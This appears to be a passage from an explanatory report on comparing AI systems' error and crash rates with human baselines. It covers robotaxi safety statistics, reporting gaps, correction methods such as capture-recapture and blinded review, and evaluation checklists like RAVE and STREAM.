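Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver, but the simulated driver's level of care depends on how its designers built it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a preprint from the same collaboration, discloses that Waymo employed four of the researchers and paid the university for part of the work. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test whether ReD behaves like careful human drivers.

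### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law uses a similar driver as its baseline. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with them than without them.

The government published draft principles in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are distracted, drunk or capable but careless. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition, so the draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems: a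 driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Neither definition has a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash. The British government expects that vehicles that drive carefully and competently will, as a group, be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle could do well in every test and still have a rare fault that shows up only after millions of miles.

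The consultation paper also cites Waymo's 85% reduction in serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. As the paper acknowledges, this figure compares Waymo with average drivers. It is therefore better evidence for the Act's second aim than for its first.

### Specialists, generalists and no care at all

In medicine, the right baseline depends on who would otherwise have seen the patient. For example, software that misses 10% of melanomas in photographs of moles would miss twice as many as a dermatologist who misses 5%, but half as many as a hurried general practitioner who misses 20%. If patients would otherwise have seen nobody, every melanoma would have gone unnoticed for the time being, but nobody would have had a false alarm. If the dermatologist has a six-month waiting list, the baseline should include the harm from waiting.

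Randomised trials largely solve this problem because the control group receives the care that patients would have had anyway. In the Penda trials in Nairobi, the control group saw clinical officers working without the AI tool. The results are relevant to Penda's decision about whether to use the tool, but a hospital where specialists see every patient would need another trial. The Swedish breast-screening trial compared AI support with two radiologists reading each scan, so its baseline differs from that of a clinic that normally uses one.

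In content moderation, people often get the cases that software couldn't settle. Meta, for instance, leaves its most complex decisions to human moderators. As a result, software and people review cases that differ in difficulty and risk.

| | Errors on easy posts | Errors on hard posts | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 4.8% |
| People | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 18.1% |

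People have a lower error rate than the software on both easy and hard posts, but their overall error rate is nearly four times the software's because most of their posts are hard. The calculation that Chen and colleagues used for streets also works here. If people had reviewed the software's mix of posts, they would have made 9 errors on the easy ones and 20 on the hard ones, an error rate of 2.9%. The software's error rate on that mix is about 1.7 times as high.

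On the people's mix of cases, the software would have an error rate of 27.2%, or 1.5 times the human rate. Which mix is better depends on the decision. A platform that wants to hand its hard cases to software, for example, should compare software and people on hard cases.

Someone also has to decide which posts are hard. If the platform relies on the software's confidence, posts that the software misclassifies with high confidence will count as easy, and people may never see them. An independent reviewer could rate a random sample of posts for difficulty instead.

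### Less harm or competent driving?

Some people think an AI system's safety record only needs to show that total harm falls, while others want it to show that the system does what a competent person would have done in each situation. Scanlon and colleagues call these approaches "positive risk balance" and "absence of unreasonable risk" in their simulation study.

Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people a year and an AI system would kill 60, including 20 whom any attentive driver would have avoided killing. The system would save 40 lives a year if we measure total harm, but if we measure competence, it would kill 20 people through mistakes for which a human driver could be taken to court.

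The main argument for judging by total harm is that delay leads to more deaths. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who found that introducing slightly safer cars early would benefit society more than waiting for much safer ones. The British government similarly argues against setting a standard above careful and competent driving, because it expects a higher standard would delay the benefits of self-driving vehicles.

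Some respondents to the call for evidence thought that even a "careful and competent" standard was too low for machines with such capabilities. The consultation paper also cites a survey report by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Public support also affects total harm, because self-driving cars can't prevent crashes if people refuse to use them.

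If a comparison measures total harm, the baseline should combine the risks of the ways passengers would otherwise have travelled. One late-night passenger might have driven home drunk, another might have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and a third might have caught a train. Using the average driver as the baseline would understate the benefit for the first passenger and probably overstate it for the third. A company could get a better estimate by asking a sample of passengers what they would have done instead.

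Under a competence standard, the baseline is what a competent driver would do in the same situation, regardless of how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. Researchers therefore need comparable situations more than comparable miles, and good results in one kind of situation can't make up for bad ones in another. Waymo partly follows this approach before releasing software. According to Kusano and colleagues' paper on collision avoidance testing, the software must do at least as well as NIEON within each group of scenarios, though not necessarily in every scenario, so that a good overall score can't hide poor performance around cyclists, for example.

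Britain's law will require both kinds of baseline. Ministers must consider the safety principles when authorising a vehicle and assess the whole self-driving fleet against them every year. Comparing the fleet's crash rates with those of the drivers it replaces can help show whether the roads have become safer. But a fleet could halve deaths and still fall short of the careful and competent standard if it kept hitting pedestrians an attentive driver would have seen.

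## What can be done when the outcomes cannot be matched exactly?

Researchers can often still work out whether the AI or the human baseline has the lower rate, and they can usually narrow the range of plausible rate ratios. The methods below are in roughly the order a researcher would try them. Each depends on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

Most of these methods can be illustrated with one invented example. An AI driving system has 10 recorded crashes per million miles, and its operator records every crash. Human drivers have 8 recorded crashes per million miles, but only 40% to 70% of their crashes are recorded, a percentage called the reporting share. Dividing 10 by 8 gives a naive ratio of 1.25, so the AI system looks 25% more dangerous.

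### Counting only the more severe events

A researcher can raise the severity threshold until both records capture nearly every event above it. In the RAVE checklist for driving studies, Scanlon and colleagues suggest using airbag deployment or a minimum change in speed on impact. Event data recorders that meet US federal rules must save data on any collision that changes the car's speed by at least 5 mph, even if no airbag deploys, so 5 mph is a practical cut-off.

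Limiting the comparison to a narrower outcome, such as airbag crashes, leaves fewer events to count. Suppose the AI system has 1 airbag crash per million miles and human drivers have 2. After 5 million miles each, the AI system would have 5 crashes and human drivers 10, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.5 would run from 0.17 to 1.46. Narrowing that interval to between 0.36 and 0.70 would take about 50 million miles each.

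Raising the severity threshold also changes what is being compared. Minor and serious crashes have partly different causes, so a system could have half the human rate of airbag crashes and still have more minor crashes than people do.

Counting injuries again raises the problem that empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure. One remedy in the checklist is to use the speed and direction of each impact to estimate how likely it was to injure somebody, then add up those probabilities instead of the actual injuries, so that an empty car counts the same as a full one. But the standard formulas tend to overestimate injuries in light impacts, and the analyst has to make assumptions about where people sat and whether they wore seat belts.

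Records would be easier to align if everyone graded collisions on the same scale. TRL, a British transport research company, has proposed a five-level scale for monitoring automated vehicles. The lowest level is light contact that nobody reports to the police, and the highest is a police-reported collision with a serious injury or a death.

### Filtering one record or scaling up the other

If minor crashes matter too, the researcher can filter the more complete record to match the less complete one, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did with Waymo's crashes. In the example, people report 40% to 70% of their crashes, so the filter should keep 4 to 7 of the AI system's 10 crashes. Dividing by the 8 recorded human crashes gives a ratio between 0.5 and 0.875.

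The filter has to reject crashes that human drivers would have left unreported, but the records often lack the detail needed to identify them. Researchers can then keep the doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against the AI system. For example, Waymo's 7.1-million-mile study counted a crash as police-reported if the company had answered "yes" or "unknown" when asked whether the police were investigating.

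The alternative is to scale up the less complete record by dividing it by the reporting share. The human rate becomes 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 crashes per million miles if the reporting share is 0.4, and 8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 11.4 if it is 0.7. The corrected ratio again lies between 0.5 and 0.875.

Filtering and scaling agree here only because the example assumes that both groups have the same mix of minor and serious crashes. If the AI system's crashes are milder, filtering will keep fewer of them, and the two ratios will differ because the filtered one covers only reportable crashes while the scaled one covers all crashes. Using both methods together, by keeping 4 AI crashes and raising the human rate to 20, would correct for the mismatch twice and give a ratio of 0.2, which is far too favourable to the AI system.

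Scaling works badly when the reporting share is low, because a small error in the share then changes the estimated human rate a lot. If the true share could be five percentage points above or below 40%, the human rate could be anywhere from 17.8 to 22.9. The same uncertainty around 70% gives a range of only 10.7 to 12.3. The share may also come from another place or period. Scanlon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the scaled results alongside results for severe crashes, which need little or no correction.

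### Claiming only what survives two definitions

When nobody can say which outcome definition is right, a researcher can use a strict one and a loose one, and claim only what holds under both. Jang did this with two definitions of a reportable crash. Blanco and colleagues did something similar for Google's early cars, using low, medium and high corrections for unreported human crashes.

Suppose the ratio of the AI system's crash rate to the human rate is 0.5 under the strict definition and 0.9 under the loose one. The researcher can claim that the AI system crashes less often than humans, but not that it crashes half as often. If the ratio under the loose definition were 1.1, the researcher could claim only that the AI system has fewer severe crashes.

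However, two definitions can share a flaw. If both rely on company accounts that leave out injuries, they will miss the same crashes. A researcher who chooses the definitions after seeing the results could also pick two that happen to agree. In their paper on building scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators publish their human benchmarks, outcomes and planned corrections before a fleet has driven far, so that other experts can object while the results are still unknown.

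### Finding the break-even share

A researcher who knows nothing about human reporting can still set an upper bound of 1.25 on the true ratio in the example, because the reporting share can't exceed 100%. If the researcher knows that the share is between 40% and 70%, the true ratio must be between 0.5 and 0.875.

The researcher can also calculate how complete the human record would have to be for the conclusion to change. At a reporting share of 80%, the corrected human rate is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, the same as the AI system's, so 80% is the break-even share. The AI system has the lower rate only if the reporting share is below 80%, and a claim that its rate is lower by a given margin requires an even lower share.

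| Claim about the AI system | Highest human reporting share at which it holds |
|---|---|
| It crashes no more often than people | 80% |
| It crashes at least 12.5% less often | 70% |
| It crashes at least 20% less often | 64% |
| It crashes at least 50% less often | 40% |

If between 40% and 70% of human crashes are on record, the first two claims hold, and the third depends on where in that range the share falls. The last holds only at the very bottom of the range. This method is useful because it gives critics a specific number to dispute. Somebody who thinks the AI system is more dangerous would have to show that more than 80% of human crashes are on record.

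The calculation also assumes that the operator has recorded every AI crash. If it has recorded only 90% of them, the AI system's true rate is 11.1 and the break-even share falls to 72%. If it has recorded less than 87.5%, the break-even share drops below 70%, and the data no longer show which side is safer across the whole range.

These bounds don't account for chance. If each side had driven 50 million miles, adding the usual 95% margins would widen the range from 0.5–0.875 to about 0.44–1.00. With 500 million miles each, the range would be 0.48–0.91. Driving more than that would barely narrow it, so money would be better spent on finding out how many crashes people report.

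### Estimating missed events from two records

Cruise's benchmark for ride-hailing drivers used the overlap between two sets of recordings to estimate how many crashes were missing. This method, known as capture-recapture, can also work with police and insurance records if the two are independent:

estimated total = (events in record A × events in record B) ÷ events in both

Suppose that over 100 million miles of human driving, the police recorded 800 crashes and insurers recorded 1,000, with 580 crashes in both records. The police recorded 58% of the insurers' crashes. If they recorded the same share of all crashes, the total was about 1,379, or 13.8 per million miles. The AI system's rate of 10 crashes per million miles would then be 0.73 times the human rate.

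That estimate is too low if a serious crash is more likely to enter both records. Separating the crashes by severity shows how large the error can be.

| Crashes | Police | Insurers | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 700 | 800 | 560 | 1,000 |
| Minor | 100 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 |

The total is now 2,000 crashes, or 20 per million miles, and the ratio falls to 0.5. But half of this total depends on only 20 minor crashes that appear in both records.

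Even within one level of severity, the records may not be independent. A driver who wants to make an insurance claim has a reason to call the police, which would again make the estimate too low. Mistakes in matching, which critics suspected in Cruise's benchmark, have the opposite effect. If wrong dates or number plates hid 80 of the 580 matches, the first estimate would rise from 1,379 to 1,600. The method also can't count scrapes that nobody would report to the police or an insurer.

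### Hiding which cases involved AI

Reviewers may judge a robotaxi's crash more harshly or more leniently if they know that no human was driving. In blinded adjudication, reviewers apply the same outcome definition to both groups' cases without knowing which group each case came from. They will still make mistakes, but should do so at similar rates for both groups, so missed events largely cancel out of the ratio.

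Crash reports are harder to disguise than diagnoses or clinical notes, because they mention sensors, remote staff and company names. These details can affect the verdict. When Jang tested a language model's judgments of whether a crash was reportable, changing the operator's name altered the answer in 14% of tests. Adding damage to a sensor, which the model had instructions to ignore, altered it in 31%. Human reviewers may be less easily swayed, but it would be sensible to remove such details before they see the reports.

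In the running example, if blinded reviewers decide that 4 of the AI system's 10 crashes and 7 of the 8 human ones meet the definition, the ratio becomes 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. Unrecorded human crashes are still missing, because reviewers can judge only the cases they receive. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this problem by counting, in both groups, the cancers that the health service later diagnosed.

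### Checking an outcome the AI could not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the AI system cannot affect. If the two groups differ on it, something else is distorting the comparison.

Suppose a hospital uses software to find pneumonia on chest scans in some wards but not others. The wards with the software record 20% more missed cases of pneumonia per patient. They also record 30% more falls, which the software can't cause or prevent. Perhaps their staff report problems more diligently, or their patients are frailer. If diligent reporting inflated both counts by the same 30%, the corrected ratio for missed pneumonia would be 1.2 ÷ 1.3 = 0.92, slightly in the software's favour. That correction is unreliable, because staff may report falls much more readily than wrong diagnoses. The difference in falls is better used as a warning that the two sets of records aren't comparable.

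Finding no difference is reassuring only if there are enough events to reveal one. The software must also have no effect on the control outcome. If the software saved nurses time and they used that time to watch patients more closely, falls would no longer be a valid control.

Good negative controls are hard to find for driverless cars, because the system does all the driving. Some studies of automatic emergency braking used crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind, assuming that the technology doesn't affect how often these happen. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a larger study found slightly fewer of these crashes among cars with the technology, and they doubt that any type of crash would work for a driverless fleet. Hail damage might be a better test of reporting. If robotaxis had twice as many recorded hail dents per hour outdoors as private cars on the same streets,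 the operator would probably be recording damage that other owners ignore.

### The RAVE checklist

The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist grew out of a meeting in Washington, DC, in January 2024. Its authors came from universities, insurers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the developers Waymo, Cruise and Torc. The checklist contains fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results.

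Scanlon and colleagues divide most of their recommendations into parts and label each part "required" or "recommended". Researchers must deal with differences in reporting, match the units of crashes and exposure, and state whether a human was supervising the cars. They must also describe their method in enough detail that someone with the same data could repeat it. The research question has to be specific. Researchers can ask whether a system has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than people driving in the same area, but asking whether it is "safer than human drivers" is too broad.

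If some bias is likely to remain, the checklist says researchers should test how much it matters or choose assumptions that understate the automated system's safety. The second option is sensible for a company that wants to prove its product is safe. A range of estimates would be more useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because a deliberate underestimate could hide a real benefit.

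The checklist also recommends publishing crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the form Tesla uses. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash while people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 while people drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Some of the labels seem too lenient. Adjusting for differences in exposure and testing how much the result depends on the method are only "recommended". Yet adjusting for where Waymo drove in San Francisco raised the human crash rate by 38%, and changing the human benchmark for minor crashes there reversed the ranking. Even the required parts apply only where the data allow, and many need expert judgment, so two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same study.

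The checklist covers fully driverless fleets. Human-supervised systems raise further problems, such as drivers choosing when to switch them on. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a standard for studies of automated driving, and Scanlon and colleagues say the checklist helped prompt this work.

### Checklists for human baselines in AI tests

When an AI model and a group of people take the same test, researchers see every answer, so no results go unreported, but readers often can't tell who the people were or how they took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

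The most detailed requirements are in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts. It sets a minimum for each item and a higher bar for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
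| Their results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | A measure of uncertainty and a reason for choosing that summary |
| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people and how long a typical question took |

Reports must also disclose important differences between the two tests, such as people answering only some of the questions. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as a danger threshold set by a panel of experts. Cost is an acceptable reason, but to get full credit the developer must support it, for instance with a rough estimate.

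McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will score too low, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In a test of medical diagnosis, low human scores would make the model seem safer. A company advertising a medical product therefore has less incentive to help its human volunteers perform well.

Developers have fallen short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 against it and found noticeable gaps, particularly in example questions and details of how developers tested the models.

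*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Such a sample is reasonable for measuring general ability, but it would be a poor baseline for software that replaces a specialist.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and others none. It criticises claims about AI matching experts that don't specify whether the experts had AI assistance. If doctors at a hospital already use AI, comparing a new system with doctors who work without AI will overstate what the system would add.

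The established medical guidelines CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI cover clinical trials and diagnostic studies of AI, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that they don't directly apply to tests of general-purpose models. It argues that when readers would expect a human baseline, they can't fully interpret a model's score without one.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can't use most of these methods without data that only the companies have. For driverless cars, they need mileage broken down by place, time and whether a test driver was aboard. For each crash, they need the type, the severity and whether any vehicle's airbag deployed. They would also need the estimated change in speed to apply a threshold based on impact speed, and a time and place precise enough to match the crash with a police report or insurance claim to use capture-recapture.

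Scanlon and colleagues want every developer to publish detailed crash and mileage data, as Waymo does, whether or not the law requires it. They work for Waymo, whose results are favorable, but independent researchers want better data too. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

For a blinded comparison, a platform would need to give reviewers random samples of posts that its software and its moderators had judged, including posts they left up. A hospital or medical software company would need to obtain patients' consent, then supply recordings of their consultations with the notes that doctors and software had written from them.

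Companies object mainly on grounds of confidentiality and cost. When the federal crash-reporting order was new, FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements* described concern about protecting proprietary data in a highly competitive industry. The Star's *Autonomous car developers lobby to defang US safety data regulations* (2022) reported that developers were lobbying to limit what they had to disclose, arguing that the requirements hindered innovation and that "dubious data without context" could drown out their work.

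Auto Innovators, the US carmakers' trade association, has complained that companies have to analyse every crash that might be reportable. It also objects that the federal data are of limited use because they don't account for miles driven or the number of vehicles. Publishing mileage would answer much of this objection. Auto Innovators (2022) also opposed a proposal to collect 30 seconds of sensor data for each crash, arguing that the volume could be enormous and that data beyond five seconds were of questionable use. That objection is stronger, because most of the methods here need only a few facts about each crash.

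In April 2024, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2024) wrote to NHTSA to call for standardised reports of driverless mileage in each jurisdiction. It argued that the agency could publish the figures in a form that protected companies' business interests. NHTSA turned down a similar request in 2026. Waymo's experience suggests that a company can publish its mileage without serious harm, although a smaller rival might not want to reveal how little it drives.

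The exact route of a single trip could reveal where a passenger lives, so Waymo publishes mileage totals for small areas of the map instead of individual trips.

An intermediary could handle data too sensitive to publish. Carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market already share data on driver assistance with the government through the non-profit MITRE, under rules that protect their intellectual property. A similar body could match robotaxi crashes with police and insurance records and publish only the totals. STREAM has a related solution for sensitive test details. An independent organisation inspects them, and the developer includes that organisation's statement in its report.

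Even full disclosure by AI companies wouldn't reveal how many crashes or mistakes people fail to report. Governments, insurers and hospitals would have to pay for better human data, and some of it can't be collected later. Lin and colleagues argue that developers and regulators should decide before deployment which comparison they want to make, and collect the necessary data from the start. For example, if a hospital introduces an AI scribe without first recording a sample of consultations, it can't check afterwards how accurately its doctors used to write their notes.
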